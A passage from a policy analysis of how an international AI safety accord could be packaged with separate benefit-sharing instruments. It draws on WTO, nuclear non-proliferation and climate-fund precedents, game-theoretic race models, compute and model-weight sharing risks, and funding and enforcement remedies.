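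The most clearly useful result for negotiators is that restrictive provisions were associated with more amendments only in agreements that included an amendment procedure. The founders of an AI accord can therefore influence how fast its rules grow through the amendment procedure they choose, whatever they decide about benefits.

### Blocking one track to gain on the other

Separate texts remove one legal basis for expansion. If the accord never mentions development, a member cannot claim that the safety body is neglecting a duty to promote it. But members can still hold up a safety decision until they get what they want from the fund.

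The World Trade Organization had a dispute of this kind. In December 2013 its members agreed on a treaty to simplify customs procedures. In a separate decision they promised not to bring legal challenges against developing countries' existing food-stockpiling programmes while they looked for a permanent solution. No text made one agreement depend on the other, but in July 2014 India refused to let the customs treaty go forward until it saw progress on food stocks. The WTO decides by consensus, so India could block the treaty alone. That November the members agreed that the protection for food stocks would last until they found a permanent solution, however long it took, and India dropped its objection.

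India's tactic delayed the customs treaty by about four months. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus, fared much worse. In 1998 it began negotiating a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, but the talks lapsed within weeks. China then would not resume them without parallel negotiations on weapons in space, which the United States refused. By the time China relaxed its position in 2003, the United States was losing interest in a ban with inspections. Pakistan later blocked the talks for other reasons, and there is still no treaty.

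In both cases, the same governments decided the two issues in one organisation. Putting the AI fund in a different organisation would make such bargains more awkward but would not rule them out, because a government can vote against an inspection budget for any reason. If Kavara's promised computing time were late, its delegate to the safety body could raise technical objections to the budget until the computing time arrived. Developing countries on the nuclear agency's board have often made a similar trade within a single organisation.

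The voting rule matters more here than the number of texts. Under consensus, Kavara could block the budget alone. In a 50-member body that decides by a two-thirds majority, it would need 16 allies. The subject of the vote matters too, because delaying a budget by a month is safer than delaying a response to a dangerous training run.

Blocking is sometimes justified. In the eight-country example, the frontier states had a reason to neglect the promised benefits once the hosts had joined. A host that can delay a vote has some protection against this, as Ukraine did when it could hold back its next batch of warheads. If the founders made blocking impossible, they would also make it harder for recipients to enforce the bargain.

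### Safety topics in the benefit forum

Members who cannot widen the safety body's mandate can raise its subjects in other forums. China's new AI organisation already lists both safety and development among its aims. The countries that signed the Paris statement called for a "global reflection" on safety together with sustainable development, intellectual property and several other subjects, and supported a UN dialogue on AI governance. Members could also raise safety at the next AI summit, which is due in Geneva in 2027 according to CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*.

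A benefit forum that discussed safety could inform countries outside the accord about the risks, and its members could pay for work such as testing models in neglected languages. But if a majority of them issued looser safety standards than the accord's, a developer facing an expensive test under the accord could cite a UN-backed text that did not require it. Still, an AI fund would have no inspectors and could not order anyone to stop a training run. A frontier state would lose less from a long argument about safety in the fund than from a long argument about development in the safety body, which holds its companies' secrets.

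### Growth that a safety body would need

The safety body's mandate would have to grow somewhat. The parties to the 1973 agreement on polar bears have never amended it, although the Arctic has changed a great deal since. An AI accord would go out of date much faster, because more efficient training would soon let developers build dangerous models below a fixed compute threshold. The founders also cannot list every dangerous capability in advance.

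Even the World Bank's growth has defenders. Clemens and Kremer (2016), in *The New Role for the World Bank*, argue that the bank is a bargain for those who want to reduce extreme poverty, because its standing and technical staff give it so much influence over policy. Einhorn thought the bank should take on more global problems, such as environmental ones, and hand over work that other organisations could do equally well.

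Her approach would suit a safety body, which should take on new work only if that work needs its inspectors or the confidential information it holds. Lowering the compute threshold would qualify, as would adding a newly discovered way of losing control of a model. Retraining workers would not, because a labour ministry or a development bank can do that without access to a company's unreleased models.

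Some cases would remain hard. Suppose inspectors discover during a routine visit that a model is very good at manipulating voters. They may be the only outsiders who know, and the harm could be serious. But if they act on it, the safety body will be ruling on political speech, and at least one frontier state is likely to leave the accord.

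## Can sharing AI resources undermine the safety accord?

Inspectors could also find a danger that the package itself created. Suppose an AI fund rewards Kavara for joining the accord by giving its universities 1,000 H100 chips. The chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year of running nonstop at 40% of their peak speed, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them about eight years. But if better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about four months three years later. That run would fall well below the accord's threshold, and the fund could not easily take the chips back.

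Dennis and colleagues warn that some kinds of sharing could spread dangerous capabilities or make competition between developers less safe. Separate instruments make these risks easier to miss. The fund's staff would count the chips they delivered, and the accord's inspectors would look for very large training runs. Unless the founders gave someone the job, nobody would assess what the donated chips could do in a few years.

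### Did peaceful nuclear aid spread the bomb?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful technology carried a similar danger, because reactors produce plutonium and the engineers who run them learn skills useful for making weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The link held even for seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

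Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, which earlier studies had left out. They found that countries receiving aid for the fuel cycle (making and reprocessing reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue weapons, even though the IAEA both provides the aid and runs the inspections.

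Neither correlation proves that the aid caused the weapons programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear aid first.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, used yearly country data from 1954 to 2000 to study power reactors instead of agreements. Countries with a reactor operating or under construction started weapons programmes in 0.51% of years, compared with 0.20% for other countries. That difference rests on only about four starts in one group and eleven in the other. If only operating reactors count, the countries with reactors have the lower rate.

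Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine logistic regressions, which estimate the odds of a yes-or-no event, with different measures of an energy programme and different controls. None showed a statistically significant effect of energy programmes, and in seven the estimated effect was to lower the odds of a weapons programme. In one model that allowed for wealth and industry, an energy programme raised the odds of pursuing weapons by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. If the base rate is 0.2% a year, 40% higher odds would raise the chance of starting a weapons programme within 20 years from about 4% to 5.5%. Miller accepts that weapons programmes are too rare for his tests to have much statistical power.

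Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because Fuhrmann studied nuclear agreements and Miller studied nuclear power industries. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. An agreement may pass on knowledge and contacts without creating a large, visible industry. In AI, a training programme is more like an agreement, while a supervised data centre is more like a reactor.

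Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues from the case of Yugoslavia that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. An AI scholarship could plausibly have this effect if the graduates all took jobs abroad.

### What kept the reactors in check

Miller attributes the weak connection between reactors and bombs largely to the countries that supplied the technology. Foreign intelligence agencies can monitor a reactor programme, and it usually comes with inspections. It also depends on imports. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that relied on imported fuel could therefore lose its supply if it was caught building a bomb.

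Suppliers used this leverage. In the 1970s the United States stopped or restricted planned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. From 1978 it required countries importing its nuclear technology to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The main exporters' group adopted the same condition in 1992.

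A government could avoid much of this attention by working in secret without an energy programme. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA could identify no weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need a large reactor from abroad to succeed.

If Miller is right, peaceful nuclear aid was fairly safe because suppliers kept checking how it was used and could cut off the fuel. An AI fund that handed out chips without checks would be giving aid without these restraints. It would also have less leverage than a nuclear supplier, since chips need electricity but no fuel from their maker.

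### When helping a laggard makes a race more dangerous

Aid can also change how much risk rivals take. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, called enmity. Since *e* is less than 1, each state would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

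Suppose, as a simplified example, that the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys its best version now, it has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of failing harmlessly and losing anyway. Let *e* be how bad losing is, on a scale where winning is 0 and a disaster is 1. The laggard's expected loss is 0.11 + 0.7*e* if it deploys and *e* if it waits, so it gambles if *e* is above about 0.37.

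A donor now raises the laggard to the leader's level of knowledge, so the laggard can deploy an equally powerful version with only a 1% risk of disaster.

| Enmity (*e*) | Laggard without help | Laggard with help | Risk from the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Waits | Deploys, with a 1% risk per attempt | Rises |
| 0.6 | Deploys, with an 11% risk per attempt | Deploys, with a 1% risk per attempt | Falls |

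The full model has the same pattern. Helping the laggard catch up raises the shared risk if enmity is moderate, or if the laggard's technology is so poor that it would not otherwise have tried to win. It lowers the risk if enmity is high and the laggard already has a reasonable chance of winning by cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for cases where cautious deployment is nearly safe, all-out deployment is moderately risky, and technical progress is either slow enough or fast enough. Their calculations suggest that the pattern holds more widely.

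Kavara is too far behind to race anyone. Helping it would not affect the race unless the help were large enough to make it a contender, which would add to the danger. The model is harder to apply to China, which is close behind the United States. If enmity (*e*) is high, the model gives some support to relaxing chip controls as part of an accord. The advice reverses at lower values of *e*, which nobody knows how to measure. Stafford and colleagues caution against using the model as a general argument for widening or narrowing a gap. Reducing enmity is the safer course, because in their model it never raises the lowest risk the rivals can achieve.

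Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with *e* at 0.3, both states can refrain from deploying their most powerful AI systems when deploying one carries more than a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, they always deploy them. A donor whose research cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further safety improvements would then reduce the danger, so sharing a large safety advance can be better than sharing a small one.

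Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain between rivals that is much like a parallel-track package. The laggard agrees not to pursue one technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the laggard is neither very close to the leader nor very far behind.

### From cash to model weights

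The table ranks AI benefits roughly from least to most dangerous for an accord, based on how much dangerous capability each could add and how hard the benefit would be to take back.

| Benefit | How it could undermine the accord | Control the giver keeps | Independence the recipient loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and connectivity | Frees other money to buy chips | Can stop the next payment | Little, apart from relying on grants |
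| Specialised applications, such as crop diagnosis | Rarely; some biology tools are an exception | Can end updates and support | Needs the supplier for repairs and changes |
| Hosted access to models | Users may seek help with attacks, or train their own model on the answers | Can monitor requests, refuse them and close accounts | Supplier may see its data, change the model or withdraw it |
| Metered compute | Can train or run models the giver has not checked | Can cap hours, vet users and stop a job | Projects end if the supply does |
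| Owned chips | Can serve any purpose and become more useful as methods improve | Little after delivery, unless inspectors have access | Little day to day; needs replacements eventually |
| Frontier model weights | Anyone with a copy can retrain the model and remove its safeguards | None over existing copies | Very little, if it has chips to run them |

The amount shared can change how resources rank by risk. A few hundred metered GPU-hours are less dangerous than unlimited access to a model that is good at designing pathogens. Cash also becomes less safe as the grant grows, because $31 million would buy the same 1,000 chips as the gift to Kavara.

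Dennis and colleagues consider basic digital infrastructure and applications for development promising and low-risk, and think donors could start on them immediately. These benefits suit poor countries without large data centres. Countries that host such centres are more likely to want chips, and their membership matters most to the accord. A benefit fund would therefore face its hardest safety decisions over the offers most likely to attract these countries.

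The nuclear restraints worked because countries kept needing foreign fuel. Metered compute would create a similar dependence, which is why Kavara's government would rather own its chips.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) makes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities one of three pillars of benefit-sharing, alongside redistribution and technology transfer. A benefit body that followed this framework would have a reason to refuse risky requests, but it would still need people who could recognise them.

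### What access is worth when open models are three months behind

All these controls matter less if a country can download a nearly equivalent model for free. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 equalled GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, on scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The gap was nearly ten months in December 2024.

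The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index of capabilities. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so the private tests may be a better guide to how the models perform on new work.

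Suppose hosted access to the best closed model is worth $8 million a year to Kavara, and the value of the best model doubles every year. A free model three months behind would be worth about $6.7 million, so the closed model would add only $1.3 million. With a ten-month gap, it would add $3.5 million. Kavara needs a benefit worth $6 million to join the accord, so hosted access wouldn't be enough in either case. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, points out that many people still pay for the best closed models because they keep making more valuable tasks possible. But a ministry that mainly wants translation and help with paperwork may not need the best closed models.

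Open models are free to download, but running a large one takes advanced chips, electricity and skilled staff. Better open models therefore make computing power a more attractive reward. They also make it riskier to share, because recipients can immediately run a nearly frontier model on the chips, with no training run for an inspector to find.

The case for withholding hosted access is weaker when an open model has the same skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Denying Kavara a closed model that can do the same would not protect anyone from such attacks. Offering it might do some good, since a company can watch for misuse on its own service, which nobody can do on a downloaded copy.

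Withholding the newest models can still give people time to prepare. Three months may be enough to repair important software, but it is very little time to get ready for a new pathogen. The three-month gap also doesn't account for models that companies have not released. Giving away the weights of an unreleased model would be much more serious than giving a ministry an account, and no later agreement could undo it.

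An accord could widen the gap. If the United States and China stopped their companies from releasing the weights of dangerous models, open models would fall behind and hosted access would again be a strong reward for joining. Eventually it might be worth the full $8 million to Kavara, which would then join and be $2 million better off than if it stayed outside. But Kavara now gets $6.7 million a year from a free model without joining anything, so it would be $4.7 million a year worse off than it is today, leaving aside the protection it would gain from the release limits. Its government could fairly say that the frontier states had taken away a free benefit and offered it back with conditions.

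## How should the package be drafted so that both sides keep their promises?

Before accepting conditional access to AI, Kavara's government would want to know who could withdraw that access and on what grounds, and whether its own duties would continue afterwards. Published proposals for AI safety agreements only partly cover these points, and they differ on whether the agreement should include benefits at all.

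### Where existing proposals put the benefits

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the lower threshold in Stauffacher's proposal. In its one-sentence benefit article, members undertake to work together in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but the article specifies no payer, sum, organisation or date. According to the preamble, the benefits of advanced AI are expected only once there is more certainty that people can develop and govern it safely, which may explain why the article is so vague. A recipient could hardly ever prove that anyone had broken this promise, as with the cooperation clause in the Biological Weapons Convention.

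A framework convention would give benefits their own protocols. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) list nine possible protocols under one parent treaty. Three concern benefits: access to safe AI, the use of AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and the sharing of income from AI. They propose negotiating the protocol on catastrophic risk early, because the harm could be enormous and could come within a few years, and because every society wants to avoid it. They add that governments can work on several subjects at once. They also argue that countries will promise to share AI's gains more readily before anyone has them, which is a reason not to delay the benefit protocols.

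Their safety protocol also covers benefits. It would create a joint laboratory, the only one allowed to develop the riskiest permitted systems, and a political council would set its priorities. The council would have to choose between, for example, a malaria vaccine and a better battery, and a narrow accord is meant to avoid such arguments.

Countries may wait a long time for a protocol. Villalobos and Maas report in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after its parent convention, although the Montreal Protocol followed its own by only four months. They would put specific duties in the parent treaty wherever governments already agree, and list the remaining protocols in advance, perhaps with deadlines. They would also make some AI benefits conditional on countries meeting their treaty obligations. They prefer a single treaty partly because two rival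 ones could emerge: an American-led agreement on model safety and a Chinese-led agreement that offers developing countries strong benefit-sharing. The founding of China's AI organisation in 2026 was a step in that direction.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep the most dangerous capabilities from outsiders. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. The coalition would enforce the bargain through its control of the chip supply, because a member expelled for breaking the rules would lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the benefit commitments from the start, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a similar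 incentive, in which a separate organisation called the "Frontier AI Collaborative" could offer membership and safe technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contains the proposal closest to a narrow accord. Its Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require audits above a compute threshold, and governments would have to pause a model's development if public AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. The treaty has no provisions on benefits. The paper names benefit-sharing and trade as the most promising incentives for joining, but does not design them. It cites research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms.

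Adan and colleagues worry that billions of people will miss out on AI's benefits, and that no existing system both spreads the technology and manages its risks. They therefore put non-proliferation in the same framework as redistribution and capacity-building, and define benefit-sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety".

These proposals pay more attention to recipients who break their promises than to donors who do. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave and keep the donated chips and model weights, and Villalobos and Maas would withhold benefits from members that ignore their duties. The proposals offer much less help to a recipient whose donor stops paying, and O'Keefe lists funding among the open problems.

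### Taking the money and leaving

A host state makes its main concessions in the first year or two, when it admits inspectors, moves chips and turns away tenants, but the benefits arrive over many years. Donors can then save money by paying less, as the eight-country example showed. If donors instead pay everything at the start, the host can take the money and leave.

Smaller payments reduce this danger. As before, Kavara needs $6 million a year in benefits to break even on membership. Suppose donors pay it $8 million at the start of each year. If Kavara took one payment and left, it would save $6 million but give up a $2 million gain in every later year. It does better by staying only if it expects the programme to last more than three further years.

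If donors paid for five years at a time, leaving would save Kavara $30 million once and forfeit $10 million in each later five-year period, so Kavara would have reason to stay only if it expected another 15 years of payments. With quarterly payments, it would need to expect only another nine months. Donors could protect themselves completely by paying at the end of each quarter, but Kavara would then risk $1.5 million every quarter by relying on them to pay.

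Instalments work badly near a fixed end date. In the last nine months, Kavara would do better to take a payment and leave, and donors who foresaw this would stop paying sooner. Extending the programme by a year every year can avoid this problem. Instalments also don't protect Kavara against upfront costs. If it had to spend $5 million on a monitored building before its first payment, donors could withdraw the next day, so the fund should pay for the building.

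Chips are harder to divide into instalments because they stay useful after delivery. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It book website, proposes a ban on superintelligence. Under its withdrawal clause, a state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. This would stop a recipient from leaving with donated chips. It would also make a cautious government like Kavara's slow to join, since Kavara would lose the chips it had bought for itself as well.

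### Remedies, and where legal linkage begins

Donors can pay into the fund before the accord opens for signature. A host can then verify that three years of funding is in the bank, and legislators cannot take it back in a later budget vote unless the fund's rules allow refunds. But legislators dislike paying for an agreement that might never take effect, so they would probably ask for a refund clause.

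With escrow, a bank or international organisation holds the donor's money and releases it to the host when an agreed event occurs, such as an inspector certifying that a site has passed. The host must comply to collect the money, and the donor cannot withhold it once the host has complied. Both have to trust whoever certifies the event.

Multi-year pledges depend on legislatures continuing to fund them. The United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014 and had paid $1 billion when Donald Trump halted payments in 2017. Some governments, however, have made legally binding pledges to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, some lasting 20 years. The facility, which began in 2006, sells bonds backed by these pledges and spends the proceeds on vaccines straight away. The United States is not a donor, and a similar bond for AI benefit-sharing might also suit European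 donors better than the United States.

An independent board makes it harder for one donor to hold up a payment over an unrelated dispute. The ozone fund's voting rule is a good model. When consensus fails, a decision needs a majority of the donors and a majority of the recipients. However, a board can only distribute money that the fund has.

An exit right would be the recipients' strongest protection, but it could destroy the accord. If hosts could drop their limits on training whenever the fund ran short, a single budget vote in Washington might release all of them at once. The ozone treaty gave countries a hearing and temporary protection from non-compliance proceedings, but no release from their limits. An AI accord could similarly let hosts stop paying their share of the inspection budget if the fund failed, while keeping the inspections and training limits in place.

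| Remedy | Whom it protects | When it becomes legal linkage |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid in beforehand | Recipients | The accord cannot take effect until the fund holds a stated sum, or donors get a refund if the accord fails |
| Escrow | Both sides | The release depends on joining or obeying the accord, as it usually would |
| Release in stages | Both sides | A binding text ties each payment to a step under the accord |
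| Multi-year pledges | Recipients | The pledge ends if the recipient leaves the accord or the accord collapses |
| Independent board | Mainly recipients | The fund's charter obliges the board to act on the safety body's findings |
| Exit right | Recipients | At once, because duties under the accord then depend on the money |

If the package needs legal links between its texts, they should go in the benefit instruments. When the fund's rules refer to the accord, the safety body only has to report whether a member is complying. But if the accord refers to the fund, as it would with an exit right, the accord's members have to decide whether the funding is adequate, which puts development finance back on their agenda.

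### A model package

The following outline applies that rule. The accord does not mention benefits, while some of the benefits depend on the accord.

| Text | Main terms | Link to the other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety accord | Closed list of purposes; high bar for adding to it; a budget for inspections only | None |
| Joint political declaration | Sums, delivery dates and a yearly meeting; not binding | Names the other three |
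| AI fund | Three years' money paid in first; one programme for all developing countries, another for host states | The host programme requires membership and compliance |
| Compute programme | A stated number of GPU-hours, delivered every quarter | Requires membership and compliance |

The accord's first article would limit the safety body to two purposes: to stop people losing control of advanced AI, and to prevent the use of AI in biological or cyber attacks that could kill large numbers of people. If inspectors came across another danger, such as a model that was very good at manipulating voters, they would inform the government of the developer's home country and take no further action.

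Members could get around a closed list by changing definitions. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows amendments only if no member votes against them, yet a majority of its 15-member council can change the definition of restricted research. Its director-general, acting alone, can also change compute thresholds for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. The model accord would copy these quick procedures for thresholds and for the list of dangerous capabilities, but every change would have to serve one of the two purposes. A panel of independent judges would decide whether each change did, and emergency changes would stay in force while the panel deliberated.

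Adding a new purpose would need the votes of three-quarters of the members, including every frontier state. Similarly, an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs a majority that includes all five recognised nuclear powers. Smaller countries would resent the frontier states' veto. Requiring every member's consent would be more equal, but it would let any one member block a response to an unforeseen danger.

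All members would contribute to the inspection budget on a fixed scale. The safety body could not accept gifts for particular projects, because a donor with a favourite cause could use them to give it new work. (The If Anyone Builds It draft permits voluntary contributions for capacity-building, which could turn an inspectorate into a development agency one grant at a time.)

The fund would use the earlier budget of $780 million a year, with $540 million for fifteen host states and $240 million for 120 other countries. Depositing three years' money would require $2.34 billion, less than the $3 billion target for the proposed UN fund. The smaller programme would pay for things like training, medical applications and model testing in neglected languages, and countries could use it without joining the accord. Some governments would take this money and never sign, which would weaken the accord.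 But these countries have no data centres to inspect, and rival donors would probably offer money without a safety condition anyway.

Host states could take part of their share as computing time. At $3 per GPU-hour, $8 million buys Kavara about 2.7 million hours a year, or 670,000 a quarter, and its universities can count the hours they receive. Dennis and colleagues note that money gives recipients the most flexibility but may not satisfy countries that want to help develop AI. They expect a full benefit-sharing system to combine several forms of help under different organisations, which is a good reason to keep the compute programme separate from the fund.

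The compute programme could also offer access to frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways an American-led project could do this for its members. Users could connect directly to a central service, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed company in each country, which would adapt it and sell access locally. A local licence gives the recipient more independence but creates another copy of the model to protect. The model package would begin with the central service. Before the programme delivered chips or a model, the safety body would check what the recipient could do with them. This check falls within the body's two purposes, but the body would have no say over which countries deserved help.

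Recipients would want protection against suddenly losing access. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, call present access to AI "fragile and reversible" and ask the G7 for binding access rights and continuity clauses. The compute programme's contracts could require suppliers to give a year's notice before withdrawing for commercial or diplomatic reasons, and allow immediate suspension only when an inspector reports a serious breach.

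The host programme is a members-only benefit, while the rest of the package has only a political link to the accord.

### When a legislature cuts the money

Suppose a donor that provides 40% of the fund refuses to renew its contribution after the first three years. Nobody has broken the accord, so inspections continue. The money already paid in lasts until the end of the third year, which gives the other donors time to look for a replacement.

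If they fail, the fund has $468 million a year instead of $780 million. If the hosts received all of it, each would get $31.2 million, $4.8 million less than a haven like Kavara needs to break even, and the other 120 countries would get nothing. Cutting every payment by 40% would leave each host $14.4 million short. The recipients on the board would disagree about how to divide the money, and the 120 would outnumber the hosts, so the founders should settle the order of payment in the charter.

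Some hosts might then leave, though they would be more likely to stay if leaving meant losing their supply of advanced chips, or if they had already paid most of the cost of joining. The package delays the damage from a budget cut and shares it out, but it cannot make a legislature pay. Even a treaty obligation might not do that. The UN Charter requires members to pay their dues, yet the United States has often been behind on them.

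### When a recipient breaks the accord

Suppose inspectors find that a company has carried out an undeclared training run in Kavara's data centre, with the government's knowledge. The safety body's council confirms the breach. Kavara's next quarterly payment of $9 million goes into escrow, and the compute programme suspends the country's hours. Kavara's hospitals keep the medical software they receive from the open programme.

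Kavara can recover the money by correcting the breach within six months. If it doesn't, the money goes to other recipients and never back to the donors, who would otherwise profit from treating a late form as a serious violation.

Losing one instalment would not deter a data centre if a developer offered it $50 million for a secret run. Threatening to cut off its chips, as O'Keefe suggests, is a much stronger penalty. Grants can make membership worthwhile for a host, but the accord will need the chip suppliers' cooperation to deter large violations.

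### When a majority wants a wider mandate

If every country in the earlier budget joined, along with two frontier states and four chip suppliers, the accord would have 141 members. Under a three-quarters rule, a proposal to add AI and employment to its purposes would need 106 votes, which the 120 countries without large data centres could supply on their own. The frontier states therefore rely on the requirement for their consent, because a high threshold alone does not protect them.

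The majority could still try to block the inspection budget until it got its way. Under the model accord, the previous year's budget would continue, adjusted for inflation, if members failed to agree on a new one. Countries in the majority could also trade votes in the council when a compute threshold came up for review, and no drafting will prevent that entirely. The yearly meeting created by the joint declaration would give them somewhere else to raise the issue of employment, and the fund could pay for work on it. Countries that wanted binding rules could negotiate a separate treaty.

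Villalobos and Maas warn that a specific treaty can lock in rules for decades because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. The model accord accepts that risk in setting its two purposes but tries to avoid it for its technical rules. If AI produced a new kind of catastrophe that fell outside both purposes, one frontier state could stop the safety body from acting on it.

### Are conditional benefits coercive?

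Critics can say that a poor country's consent means little when a few foreign suppliers control a technology that its hospitals and schools need. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) discuss benefit-sharing in the context of existing power imbalances and see the rivalry between the United States and China as strongly influencing who receives AI's benefits. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from a programme led by a Chinese and a British-based researcher, argues that export controls and technology blockades make countries less willing to cooperate on AI safety.

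One reply is that an offer differs from a threat. If Kavara can refuse new computing time and be no worse off than before, the offer only adds to its choices. This argument works for new benefits but fails if the frontier states first take away something Kavara already has, as they would by restricting open models.

An offer can exploit someone's need without making them worse off, so the content of the condition matters too. Asking Kavara to let inspectors see how it uses donated chips addresses a danger the chips create, unlike asking for its vote at the UN or for the removal of another country's telephone equipment. The condition is also easier to defend if the donors are also bound by it. In the model package, American and Chinese data centres would face the most inspections, and recipients would fill half the seats on the fund's board.

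None of this fully answers the objection for host states, because the package relies partly on the threat of losing chips, which is a form of pressure. The If Anyone Builds It draft goes much further. It denies AI chips to non-members and permits cyber sabotage or military action, as a last resort, against any country that is developing superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. It justifies this as self-defence, on the grounds that a superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone.

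A milder version of that argument supports pressure on hosts. A country that lets developers avoid safety rules puts other countries at risk, so they have a legitimate interest in stopping it. The argument doesn't apply to a country with no large data centre, because its absence from the accord endangers nobody for now. So a clinic that lost its diagnostic software because of what a foreign company did in Kavara's data centre would have a much stronger complaint than the data centre's owner would have if chip deliveries depended on inspections.
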